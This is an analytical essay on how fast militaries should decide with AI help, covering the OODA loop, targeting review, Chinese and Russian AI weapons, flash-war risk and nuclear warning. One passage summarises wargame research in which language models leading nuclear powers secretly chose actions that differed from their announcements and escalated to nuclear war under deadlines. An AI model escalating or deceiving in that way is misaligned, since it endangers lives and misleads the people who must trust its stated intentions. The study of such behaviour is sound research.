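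A radar operator can meet these conditions, at least in training. He sees thousands of tracks and soon learns what each one was. An officer who approves strikes on buildings usually gets much poorer feedback. Analysts can tell him the next day whether the building collapsed, but it may take months to find out who was inside, and often nobody tells him. If he approves a wrong target and hears nothing, he may conclude that his judgement was good. Twenty years of such experience can make him faster and more confident without making him more accurate.

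Wood and Rebera add that judgement may be a finite resource, which suggests that officers should save it for the cases that need it. But those cases can be hard to recognise. A target with an old but tidy record looks routine, and an experienced officer would probably approve it quickly. He can safely rely on intuition to recognise a weapon on a video or a familiar pattern on radar, because he can see the relevant cues and has learned from past mistakes. To judge a building that somebody classified years ago, he needs a recent image and time to look at it.

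## When does deciding faster help, and when does waiting?

People who say that the faster side wins usually cite John Boyd, the air force colonel who described the OODA loop, and he did write something close to it. In briefing slides that the US Air Force's university press published as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), he advised that to win "we should operate at a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries". He was blunter in another slide, reproduced in *Boyd's Big Ideas* (2010): "He who can handle the quickest rate of change survives." Both ideas came from his work on fighter aircraft, and he spent much of the rest of his life adding conditions to them.

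### What Boyd wanted speed for

Boyd taught air combat in Nevada for six years. According to Grant Hammond, who edited the *Discourse*, Boyd had a standing bet of $40 that he could start with another pilot on his tail and beat him within 40 seconds, and he never lost it. Such a fight depends on how fast a pilot can change from one manoeuvre to another. If the pilot being chased turns left and then reverses before his pursuer has finished turning, the pursuer is reacting to a turn that is already over. After a few such changes, the pursuer is confused and starts to make mistakes.

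Boyd applied this to war in general. He wanted commanders to shorten their own time and stretch out the enemy's, until the enemy's picture of the battle was so out of date that his decisions stopped making sense. The advantage comes from the gap between the two sides, which a force can widen with decoys, jamming or surprise, without making its own decisions faster. *Not So Fast! Boyd OODA Looping Is More Than Speed* (2015) quotes a similar reading of Boyd, in which relative tempo and changes of rhythm matter more than absolute speed.

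*Initial Thoughts On Boyd* (2019) distinguishes between cases where the advantage of speed compounds and cases where it stays constant. In a dogfight it compounds, because each quick move makes the opponent's next decision worse. In a financial market it stays constant, because a faster trader profits from each piece of news but does not damage his rivals' understanding. In targeting, a strike on a headquarters or a radar can work like a move in a dogfight, but a strike on the four-hundredth warehouse is more like a trade, and making it an hour sooner usually adds little.

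### Why orientation mattered most

In a 1987 briefing, which two of his associates edited as *Organic Design for Command and Control* (2026), Boyd called orientation the *Schwerpunkt*, a German military term for the main effort. By orientation he meant the images and expectations through which people make sense of events, which he thought came from inheritance, culture, past experience and the situation itself. Orientation mattered most to him because it shapes what people look for, decide and do.

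Boyd's own diagram of the OODA loop is more complicated than the four-step circle in most drawings. Arrows labelled "implicit guidance and control" run from orientation directly to observation and to action, so a practised person can act without a separate decision. Boyd also labelled each decision a hypothesis and each action a test. On that view, a strike on a building tests a belief about who is inside, and the force learns from it only if someone finds out who was there.

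Boyd's views are awkward for people who cite him to sell AI to armed forces. He complained that after failures such as the evacuation of Saigon and the abandoned attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in 1980, the official remedy was always more sensors, computers and displays in one all-knowing system. He preferred leaders and subordinates to share experiences until they understood each other with few words, which would also save time. He cited General Yeshayahu Gavish, who spent most of the 1967 war at his subordinates' command posts or flying between them. By listening to their radio networks, Gavish once caught and corrected an "entirely false" impression of the battle at a subordinate's headquarters.

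Boyd might still have welcomed software that summarises ten thousand reports, but such software does part of the orienting because it affects what the commander sees. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) distinguishes this from automation bias, in which the officer can still see the alternatives. In the "triage trap", the software has already filtered them out, so the officer can only approve or reject the one remaining target. He may decide quickly, but much of the thinking took place earlier, when somebody trained and configured the system.

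### Fast in the wrong direction

Chuck Spinney, who worked with Boyd, explains in *Speed versus Quickness* how the faster side can lose. In his example, side B decides faster than side A, but A has spent months persuading B that the attack will come somewhere else. When A attacks, B rushes to the wrong place. The Allies did roughly this in 1944. They invented an army under General Patton to threaten Calais, fed the Germans false reports about it, and read enough German signals to know the deception was working. Spinney thinks German units in the field decided faster than Allied ones, but Hitler held back armoured reinforcements from Normandy long enough for the Allies to secure a beachhead.

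Spinney concludes that A really had the quicker loop, because it controlled the pace of events. That saves the theory but makes it much less useful. If the "quicker" side is whichever side controls events, that side wins almost by definition, so the theory gives no reason to shorten a review. Normandy is evidence against the theory if "quicker" means fewer minutes per decision.

When information is poor or orientation is flawed, faster processing may only hasten a bad decision, according to the Government of Canada's *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat* (2023). In Minab the flaw was an old database entry, which faster processing could not correct.

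An enemy can also learn what the software overlooks. Talbert describes an exercise in which his team used AI to watch hotel cameras. A man from the opposing team left by a side exit with his head down, wearing a simple disguise, and the system gave that camera's footage a lower priority. An analyst later rewound the footage by hand and recognised the man by his uneven walk. Talbert does not claim that one exercise proves this, but deception in war is old and there is no reason to expect software to end it.

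*Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* (Daniels, 2021) adds that trying to outpace the enemy's loop assumes that the enemy decides in much the same way. A force can also go through its own loop so fast that its actions no longer relate to what the enemy is doing. Daniels would rather have it act when its advantage is greatest, which may be later.

### Quick victories, long wars

One of Boyd's slides quotes Napoleon: "I may lose a battle, but I shall never lose a minute." From the Green Notebook's *The Weakness of OODA* (2021) points out that Napoleon won most of his battles, but his victories also provoked an alliance that ended his empire. The essay also cites Iraq, where few people would call three decades of American and Western efforts a success. McChrystal's faster raids there may have been a great tactical achievement, but they did not settle the war.

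Daniels doubts that the OODA loop, devised for two pilots, also works for whole armed forces, which contain many connected loops running at different speeds. The strategist Colin Gray, quoted in Commoncog's *Much Ado About the OODA Loop*, thought it could apply even to strategy and politics. Gray may be right that governments also observe, orient, decide and act, but a government may take months to accept defeat, and destroying its launchers twice as fast will not necessarily halve that time.

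Speed also exhausts the force that uses it. The German victory over France in 1940 was one of Boyd's main examples of winning through speed. A year later the German army covered about two-thirds of the way from the Soviet border to Moscow in under four weeks, then paused, partly because its supplies could not keep up, and it never took the city. A force that strikes a thousand targets a day quickly uses up its missiles and tires its aircrews. An enemy who survives the first weeks may be content to wait, and Spinney recalls a North Vietnamese remark that the Vietnamese could wait longer than the Americans.

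Boyd's admirers reply that he never recommended constant haste. Hammond writes that Boyd's idea of rapidity included knowing when to slow down, and Lenane (2015), in *The Long Slow OODA Loop*, explores when a slower tempo makes sense. They are probably right, in which case Boyd's theory does not support a general demand for faster decisions.

### Cheaper prediction, dearer judgement

In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) draw on economics to divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action, which roughly match Boyd's four steps. They use "prediction" to mean filling in missing information, so recognising a launcher in a satellite image counts as prediction even though the launcher is already there. "Judgement" means deciding what the possible results are worth, such as how much it matters to destroy the launcher and how much it matters to spare the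 people picking fruit nearby.

AI makes predictions easier to produce. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this to increase the demand for judgement, because the two are used together. If software finds 200 possible launchers where analysts used to find 20, somebody has to decide 200 times whether a strike is worthwhile.

A commander can avoid most of this work by making the judgement once, as a rule that software applies to every case. This is possible only if he can define the conditions precisely, and it concentrates power in whoever writes the rule. If the cases vary too much for a rule, more of the decisions fall to junior people, who then have to understand local politics as well as the software. Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks accordingly:

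| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines do well (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

The most dangerous combination is clear goals and sparse data. "Destroy the launchers" is a clear instruction, but if the images are poor, software can mistake lorries for launchers and attack them.

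In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb find in a formal model that prediction makes judgement more valuable only as long as judgement is not too difficult. Even if judgement becomes more valuable, armed forces may use prediction without providing more judgement, as the Pentagon's cuts to its civilian-harm staff show.

Goldfarb and Lindsay also wrote before language models could draft a legal evaluation of a strike, which looks much like judgement. They could answer that the models predict what a lawyer would write, and that people still have to choose the values the models apply.

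Goldfarb and Lindsay's warning about the enemy has held up better. They expected opponents to change the problem once AI had become good at solving it, which they thought might make wars longer and less decisive. Iran's turn to cheap drones and attacks on oil facilities fits that expectation, though it is only one case. In a later article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they add that war may not provide the good data and clear judgement that commercial AI depends on.

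### How soon the chance goes, and what a mistake costs

How long a commander should take to decide depends mainly on how soon he will lose the chance to act and how much harm a mistake would do. He cannot use this theory to calculate a number of minutes. The entries in this table are rough judgements, and a particular case may differ.

| Decision | How soon the chance goes | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
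| Firing at an incoming missile | Seconds to a few minutes | Very high if the object is an airliner or a friendly aircraft |
| Firing at a drone near a base | Seconds to minutes | Often low, if nobody is on board or underneath |
| Striking a mobile launcher | Minutes | High if it is a lorry, or if civilians are close |
| Killing a leader in a city | Minutes to hours, but the chance may return | Very high, and political as well as human |
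| Bombing fixed sites in a planned campaign | Days or longer | Very high, and one bad record can affect many strikes |

Missile defence is the strongest case for letting machines act, within conditions people set before the battle. White (2026), of the US Army War College, wants commanders to require near-certainty in an ambiguous crisis and to accept less certainty in fast defensive fighting. The *Vincennes* and the Patriot batteries show why the conditions matter, since a decision can be urgent even when a mistake would do serious harm.

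Firing quickly is often easier to justify when the target appears to be a drone. If a crew mistakenly destroys a hobbyist's drone over an empty field, the owner loses some money. The same quick decision would be reckless if the object might be a light aircraft, or if the wreckage would fall on a crowded street.

A mobile launcher is the best example for advocates of faster targeting. In *Ensuring Decision Advantage on the Future Battlefield*, Convery (2021) explains that a launcher may stop only briefly to prepare and fire, and that destroying it during that stop prevents it from reloading. He cites a US Army test in 2020 in which AI helped cut the time from detecting a target to firing at it from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, with a person still approving the shot. Suppose a launcher stays for ten minutes on average and is as likely to leave in one minute as in the next. The chance that it is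 still there would be 14 per cent after 20 minutes and 97 per cent after 20 seconds. But Convery describes the 20-second result as a single engagement in a test, and a person who decides within 20 seconds cannot have checked much.

A leader in a city may also leave soon, but he will probably be found again, and nobody can undo his death or the deaths of his neighbours. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Annett (2026) expects faster decision-making to bring victory, but still favours keeping a person in the loop for "commitment-sensitive decisions" like this one.

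In a planned campaign, the targets often cannot move, and time pressure comes from the commander's own schedule or from fear that the enemy will act first. Some decisions at this level also begin with a question that software cannot settle. In a scenario Farnell describes for the Modern War Institute, an adversary closes the waters around an island chain for three days, and the US president must choose whether to enter them, show force from outside or apply pressure elsewhere. AI could draft plans for all three options within minutes, but the staff would still have to agree on what the president wants to achieve and how much risk he will accept, and they have time to do so.

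### A model of the wait

A simple model shows how urgency and the cost of mistakes combine. All its numbers are assumptions. The chance that the target is still there after *t* minutes is exp(-*at*), where *a* is the rate at which it escapes. With *a* = 0.02, it stays for 50 minutes on average. The chance that a strike would be a mistake starts at 20 per cent and falls as the staff check the target, so that *e*(*t*) = 0.2 exp(-*kt*), where *k* is the speed of checking. A correct strike is worth 1, a wrong one costs 10, and a target that escapes is worth nothing. The expected value of striking after *t* minutes is then:

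V(t) = exp(-at) × [1 - 11e(t)]

The 11 is there because a mistake costs 10 and also loses the 1 that a correct strike would have gained.

| Checking speed | Time before the strike | Target still there | Chance of a mistake | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (*k* = 0.1) | 2 minutes (forced) | 96% | 16% | -0.77 |
| Slow (*k* = 0.1) | 26 minutes (best) | 60% | 1.5% | 0.50 |
| Fast (*k* = 0.5) | 2 minutes (forced) | 96% | 7% | 0.18 |
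| Fast (*k* = 0.5) | 8 minutes (best) | 85% | 0.3% | 0.82 |

When checking is slow, a commander who must strike after two minutes would do better never to strike, an option with a value of 0. The best wait is about 26 minutes, even though the target escapes 40 per cent of the time. If AI makes checking five times faster, the best wait falls to about 8 minutes and the value rises to 0.82, because the commander decides sooner and makes fewer mistakes. Shortening the deadline without speeding up checking only does harm, and even with faster checking, a two-minute deadline loses most of the gain.

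Waiting too long is also a mistake. A cautious commander who still took 26 minutes after checking had become faster would get a value of only 0.60, because more targets would escape while he looked for errors that the staff had almost certainly found. Faster checking matters even more for the launcher that stays for ten minutes on average (*a* = 0.1), where it shortens the best wait from 15 minutes to 5 and raises the value from 0.11 to 0.50.

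The best wait depends heavily on what a mistake costs. With slow checking and *a* = 0.02, these are the results:

| Cost of a wrong strike | Best wait | Certainty needed before a strike is worth making |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 minutes | 50% |
| 10 | 26 minutes | 91% |
| 100 | 48 minutes | 99% |

The last column gives a rough basis for White's advice to demand more certainty in some situations than in others, if the software's confidence scores are accurate.

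Some of the model's simplifications matter more than others. It assumes that the staff correct any error they find, so the force strikes the correct target instead. If they simply cancelled the strike, the best wait would be 27 minutes instead of 26, but the value would fall from 0.50 to 0.39. The model also treats an escape as harmless. If every escape counted as a loss of 5, because the launcher would go on to fire at a town, the best wait would fall to about 8 minutes. Finally, the model assumes that checking eventually finds every error. If one target in ten contained an error that no check could reveal, such as one shown only by a record in a separate system, the value would be negative however long the commander waited.

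The law also differs from the formula because an attacker cannot offset an unlawful strike with several good ones. A positive value therefore never makes a strike lawful.

People also disagree about how bad an error would be. A commander whose troops are under fire, a government worried about its allies and a family living next to the target would each replace the 10 with a different number. Choosing that number is a judgement in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense. Even before anyone has looked at the target, the choice can change the best wait by more than half an hour.

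## Are rivals deciding faster, and what if both sides speed up?

A commander who waits also has to consider what his enemy will do in the meantime. Ross Coffman, a retired general, told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran want to replace human decision-makers with machines, but he gave only one example and no evidence. He may know things that are classified. The public evidence supports the narrower claim that China wants its officers to decide faster and that Russia has probably used drones that choose their own targets.

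### What the Chinese army is trying to buy

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), describe war fought with AI as "intelligentised". For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA sent to suppliers in 2023 and 2024, using a language model to translate them and reading many by hand. The PLA asked for software to combine intelligence about a target from several sources, predict how political crises will develop, and control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Much of this is meant to speed up decisions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, also says the PLA wants AI so that it can act before its adversaries do (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

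But most of the tools for commanders in these requests are meant to help commanders decide, not to replace them. Probasco and her colleagues set aside most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles, so their study offers little evidence about weapons that select targets. They found no request for a major weapons system. Many of the contracts were small and ran for three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. The requests don't show whether a product worked or whether any unit uses it.

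The PLA has its own reasons for wanting these tools. It has not fought a major war since 1979, and FPRI (2025), an American foreign policy institute, describes the PLA's AI war games and planning models as a substitute for combat experience. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA's leaders do not trust their officers' judgement. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* suggests that if corruption among senior officers continues, the leadership could turn to AI-enabled command to bypass disloyal officers.

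This motive could support Coffman, since leaders who distrust their officers have a reason to give the officers' work to software. But the Communist Party guards its control of the army closely, so it would be strange for the Party to give a program authority that it denies to a general. Software seems more likely to limit what junior officers may decide, while the leadership keeps the most important decisions for itself.

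### Chinese doubts about speed

Many Chinese specialists share the worries of Western critics. *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (Bresnick, 2024) reviewed more than 50 Chinese academic articles, most by people connected to the PLA or the defence industry. The vast majority expressed fear that faster operations, and perhaps delegating decisions to machines, could make a conflict escalate uncontrollably. Some expected countries to rush systems into service before testing them properly. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* found similar misgivings about unreliable systems, and complaints about the PLA's own data and testing. Wang Ronghui, a PLA scholar cited in Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026), accepts that AI makes fighting more efficient but argues that winning takes human initiative and creativity.

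These scholars do not set policy, and Bresnick saw no sign that Beijing would soon change its official guidance, which holds that China can control the escalation of a crisis and even benefit from it. Other Chinese writing is much bolder. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), based on 52 articles from party-affiliated media, describes a future battlefield dominated by AI and autonomy. An American official can therefore find Chinese authors to support almost any view of what China intends.

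In public the Chinese government favours human control. In March 2026 a defence ministry spokesman, Jiang Bin, said that all relevant weapons "must be put under human control", and he criticised the United States for risking the opposite, according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. Such statements are easy to make and useful in diplomacy, so they are weak evidence of what the PLA does. American officials also promise that people will make the decisions, and outsiders have as much reason to ask them how that will work.

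### Drones that lose their pilots

Russia comes closer to Coffman's description. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported that Russian forces were using the V2U, a drone that uses an onboard AI computer to search for and select targets. If the report is right, the V2U is an autonomous weapon. Ukraine has an interest in making Russian weapons look alarming, but it also has captured drones to examine.

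Russian commanders have not necessarily handed over their decisions to AI. When a drone's radio link is jammed, its operator can no longer approve what it does, so designers have to choose between a drone that continues alone and one that fails. Ukraine uses computer vision for much the same reason. A person still decides whether to launch the drone and where to send it. Russian artillery became faster largely because drone crews could report directly to gun crews.

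There is little evidence on the other two countries, North Korea and Iran. North Korean state media reported in March 2025 that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of attack drones equipped with AI, but did not explain what the AI did. Iran's best-known attack drone, the Shahed-136, normally flies to coordinates that a person enters before launch. In December 2024, Russia, North Korea and Belarus were the only states to vote against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. The vote suggests that Russia and North Korea do not want limits on such weapons, but it does not show what they have built.

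### Why each side expects the other to rush

Robert Work asked how the United States would respond if its competitors chose machines that made faster but worse decisions. A planner who takes this possibility seriously may speed up decisions without knowing what the competitor has done. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make its rival feel less safe, and the rival responds with similar steps.

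The dilemma is already visible between the United States and China. Jiang was responding to reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. Probasco and colleagues see the PLA's short contracts as another reason for the United States to reform its purchasing. Each reaction is reasonable by itself, but a Chinese analyst could use the American reforms to justify even shorter contracts.

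A simple game shows when fear of a rival's speed is enough to make a country hurry. Suppose each side either keeps a human check on its strikes or drops it. These invented scores show how good each outcome is for one side:

| | The rival keeps the check | The rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the check | 4 | 0 |
| Drop the check | 3 | 2 |

Both sides do best if both keep the check, because then neither starts a war by mistake. But a side that keeps it alone gets the worst result. If *p* is the probability that the rival keeps its check, a side gets 4*p* on average by keeping its own and 2 + *p* by dropping it, so keeping it is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. A government that thinks the chance is one-half will drop its check, even though it would prefer that both sides keep theirs.

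In this version, claims like Coffman's can help bring about what they describe, because they lower the estimate of *p*. If dropping the check when the rival is careful were worth 5 instead of 3, each side would drop it whatever it expected the other to do, and reassurance would be useless. Advocates and critics disagree partly about which version is closer to the truth, which depends on how much a fast attacker gains and how many of the extra decisions are wrong.

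In either case, rivals would find it hard to reassure each other. Inspectors who can count missiles cannot see from outside how long an officer looks at a screen, and a force could change the software's settings overnight. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) explains that the AI dialogue and incident channel agreed in September 2026 have no enforcement or verification. They are confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. In the game, they could help by raising *p*.

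If both sides speed up, they have less time to correct mistakes. Suppose a mistaken strike leads to six retaliations in turn. The two governments have six hours to telephone each other if each retaliation takes an hour to approve, but only six minutes if each takes a minute, which is too short to brief most leaders on even the first one.

### Can a war start like a market crash?

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, calls the extreme case a "flash war". He takes the name from the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when an automated program was selling a large number of futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index. Other programs reacted to the falling price, and many traders withdrew. The Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell by almost 1,000 points during the day and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour.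 Nobody planned the crash, and the programs reacted to one another too quickly for people to step in.

Scharre fears that opposing military systems could react to one another in the same way, turning an accident or a misread manoeuvre into an exchange of fire. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices move too fast, and regulators extended them after 2010. Scharre points out in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no such protection.

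The analogy fails in several ways, some of which make war look safer than a market. Electronic orders take a fraction of a second, but ships and aircraft take hours to reach a fight, so a rapid exchange can involve only weapons already within range, with cyber attacks the main exception. Traders who withdrew in 2010 made the crash worse by leaving nobody to buy, whereas an army that stops shooting usually makes a battle smaller. Scharre himself expects it to take decades for people to leave the decision loop, according to a summary of his interview with Rodriguez, a podcast host.

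Other differences make war more dangerous. In 2010 the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. It could do that because every trader was using its market, but no authority has that kind of control over two armies. Deaths are also irreversible, whereas the exchanges cancelled some of the most absurd trades afterwards.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes circuit breakers for military AI, modelled on those for individual stocks. If only one side installs them, they might still stop its own systems from overreacting. But a pause could leave its forces exposed, and an enemy who learned what triggers a pause could cause one before attacking. Circuit breakers that stop both sides would need an agreement before the crisis.

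### A game with people, and a game with language models

There has been no flash war to study, so researchers have used war games. In 2020 Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, which includes a game about a conventional conflict between forces with AI and autonomous systems. The players could choose how much autonomy to give their machines. They used these settings to show resolve, because a player who lets weapons fire on their own signals to an opponent that he may not be able to hold them back.

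In one exploratory game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. The researchers also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially an opponent's signals that it wants to de-escalate. A single game can show how such escalation might happen, but not how likely it is.

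In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) replaced the players with language models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action that could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a side's choice with a more violent one, and only that side knew it was an accident.

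Nine games had no stated deadline, and twelve did. These are the wins, leaving out games in which a model played itself:

| Model | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 also escalated further when it had a deadline. On Payne's scale, 125 is nuclear signalling, 450 is the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is full nuclear war. GPT-5.2's median peak score rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in every deadline game. In one, it mostly showed restraint for 18 turns, then ordered a broad nuclear campaign on its last move, which the accident rule turned into full nuclear war. Claude's median peak score stayed at about 850 in both conditions.

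Payne's deadlines limited the number of turns, not the time the models had to think, so the games do not test whether hurried thinking leads to worse decisions. They show what may happen when a losing side believes it is about to lose its last chance. A war in which both sides strike quickly could also create that belief, because a leader who expects to lose his missiles within the hour has one last chance to use them.

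Payne admits that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the stories around them, since some deadline scenarios also involved regime survival or fear of a first strike. The samples are small, and newer models may behave differently. League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, raise another doubt. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear states. The players avoided war when they set their own goals, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the analysts told the side with the new weapons to settle the dispute on its own terms.

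League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players could write any move, whereas Payne's chose from a list. They do not claim to know which difference mattered, but they estimate that a few hundred runs with one model could show which one did. If it was the goal, an officer who asks a planning tool how to win by Friday may get more dangerous advice than one who asks how to end the crisis, no matter how long either officer spends reading it.

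### Minutes before a nuclear launch

Decision time is shortest, and mistakes are worst, in nuclear command. Under launch on warning, a country that detects a missile attack fires its own missiles before the attack can destroy them. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons*, China is developing early-warning systems that would make launch on warning possible, giving it a stronger reason to use AI to process the data. AI may also make the policy more tempting. In Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018), experts convened by RAND warned that better tracking could convince countries that an enemy can find their nuclear forces.

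On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had minutes to decide what to report. He used common sense and concluded that something was wrong, and he did not report an attack (Defense One, 2015). He later explained that a real first strike would hardly consist of only five missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for launches.

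US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, argues that AI could give leaders more time. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, said in October 2024 that advanced systems could inform people faster but that a human must always make the decision. The argument is sound but limited. Suppose missiles take 30 minutes to arrive. If assessing the warning takes 6 minutes, briefing the president takes 4, and sending and carrying out the order takes 10, the president has 10 minutes to decide. If AI cuts the assessment to 2 minutes, he has 14.

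But if missiles from a nearby submarine arrive in 15 minutes, the same steps take too long, by 5 minutes without AI and 1 minute with it. Faster software cannot solve that problem, but a government can by keeping enough weapons where a first strike cannot destroy them, such as on submarines at sea. It then does not have to launch before it is sure.

Faster processing also cannot shorten all of the time before a launch decision. Soviet ground radar could confirm the satellites' alarm only once real missiles had risen above the horizon, however fast the computers were. AI might have recognised that the satellites were detecting sunlight and prevented the alarm. If it had instead confirmed the alarm within a second, Petrov would have had more minutes to decide and a stronger reason to believe the alarm.

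Adam Lowther, an American deterrence specialist, draws the opposite conclusion from short warning times. Kritik Bakış's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* quotes his view that the United States may need an automated system to respond to a nuclear attack. Such a system would make retaliation more certain if the country's leaders were dead, which might deter an attacker. Scharre describes an "always/never" dilemma, in which nuclear weapons must always work when someone with authority orders their use, and never otherwise. Automation helps with the first requirement but puts the second at risk, because no person in Petrov's position could stop a false alarm from triggering a launch.

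In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This rules out Lowther's system in principle, but it does not cover the warning data a leader relies on or how long the leader has to question it. In November 2026 Trump and Xi went beyond nuclear weapons. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

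No written statement from the talks includes the understanding that humans will stay in charge of military AI, and the Chinese state news agency reported only that Xi had said AI should remain under human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Even a commander who approves a target in 20 seconds is involved in the decision. Liao warns in VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make.

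An incident could test these promises before anyone has defined them. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that experts in an unofficial US-China dialogue warned about AI interference with nuclear command networks. If it happened, they say, the affected government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. A working hotline would help more in those minutes than faster analysis, because the government would need to know what the other had intended. Wider nuclear arms control offers little support. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, though it suggests that agreements on AI and nuclear weapons may be easier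 to reach than others.

### If only one side waits

Advocates of speed can accept all these dangers and still argue that one country cannot remove them on its own. A country that slows down alone may tempt its rival to attack. Annett argues that acting at the speed of AI brings more advantage than waiting for international norms, which develop slowly.

Payne's games lend this some support. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 repeatedly announced restraint and then showed it. Its opponents learned that they could escalate safely, and it lost all four games against them despite having more nuclear weapons on average. When it played itself without a deadline, the game lasted the full 40 turns. Restraint seems to have been much safer when both sides practised it. Yet GPT-5.2 lost because its opponents predicted that it would not respond, not because it decided too slowly. A country can still respond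 firmly after taking an hour to make sure who attacked it.

Whether it has that hour depends on its defences. In the game above, a side that kept its check while its rival dropped its own scored 0. With automatic missile defences, dispersed aircraft and submarines that a first strike could not find, it might score 1.5 instead. It would then keep its check if it thought the chance of its rival doing the same was above one-third, rather than two-thirds. Its rival would also gain less by rushing.

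The objection is therefore strongest where a fast attack could destroy the means of responding to it. If China could choose a thousand targets in an hour, American forces would need to hide, move and shoot down missiles faster, but they would gain little by spending less time checking their own target files.

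## Can review be made faster without being made weaker?

A force that needs to decide sooner can try to check its target files faster instead of checking them less. In the waiting-time model above, faster checks let a commander strike earlier with fewer mistakes, while shortening the deadline without speeding up the checks only did harm.

Dan Summers makes the general case for redesigning strike review rather than abandoning it in the October 2026 War on the Rocks essay where he imagined an enemy commander in a compound near a cultural site. He thinks Western forces cannot get the full benefit of AI while keeping their present way of reviewing strikes. He wants allied governments to agree which judgements must stay human before the software is in widespread use. He expects these changes to require more trust in the technology than governments now find comfortable.

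### Approving a kind of strike in advance

A targeting cell could handle launchers the way automated air defences handle missiles, with people setting the limits before a target appears. The commander might approve up to five strikes before six the next morning on launchers that two different sensors have identified and that are on open ground north of a river, with no building within 300 metres. When a launcher appears, the duty officer only has to confirm that it meets the conditions, which might take a minute. Lawyers and analysts might need several hours to write the conditions, but they would do this in advance, so it would not delay a strike.

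Nobody approving an attack in advance can list every reason not to carry it out. Even at sea, where few objects fly towards a warship as a missile does, the *Vincennes* destroyed an airliner. There are many more ways to be wrong on land, where a rule such as "no building within 300 metres" does not protect people picking fruit in the open. Advance approval therefore suits empty ground and short periods much better than cities.

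Crews can also misunderstand the limits. After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, the US Army had crews keep their launchers on standby, so that firing would take a deliberate human step. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an officer then ordered launchers to "ready" only to prepare them. He either did not know or had forgotten that the system would now fire automatically. The system fired and killed an American navy pilot.

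### More time where more is at stake

American forces have long required higher-level approval for strikes expected to kill more civilians. Drinkall (2025) explains in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* that if the estimated deaths exceed a set limit, the secretary of defence or the president must approve the strike. The limit was 30 deaths during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and reportedly 35 for urban strikes in Afghanistan in 2008.

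A cell could vary the time spent on each target as well as the rank of the reviewer. If 20 reviewers work ten hours each, they can give each of 1,000 targets 12 minutes. In the same total time, they could spend an hour on each of the 100 targets with the most at stake and almost seven minutes on each of the other 900.

But somebody has to sort the targets first, using records that may be wrong. The school in Minab was on the list as a military site, so it could easily have gone into the short queue. A numerical limit also gives staff who want a quick answer a reason to produce an estimate just below the limit.

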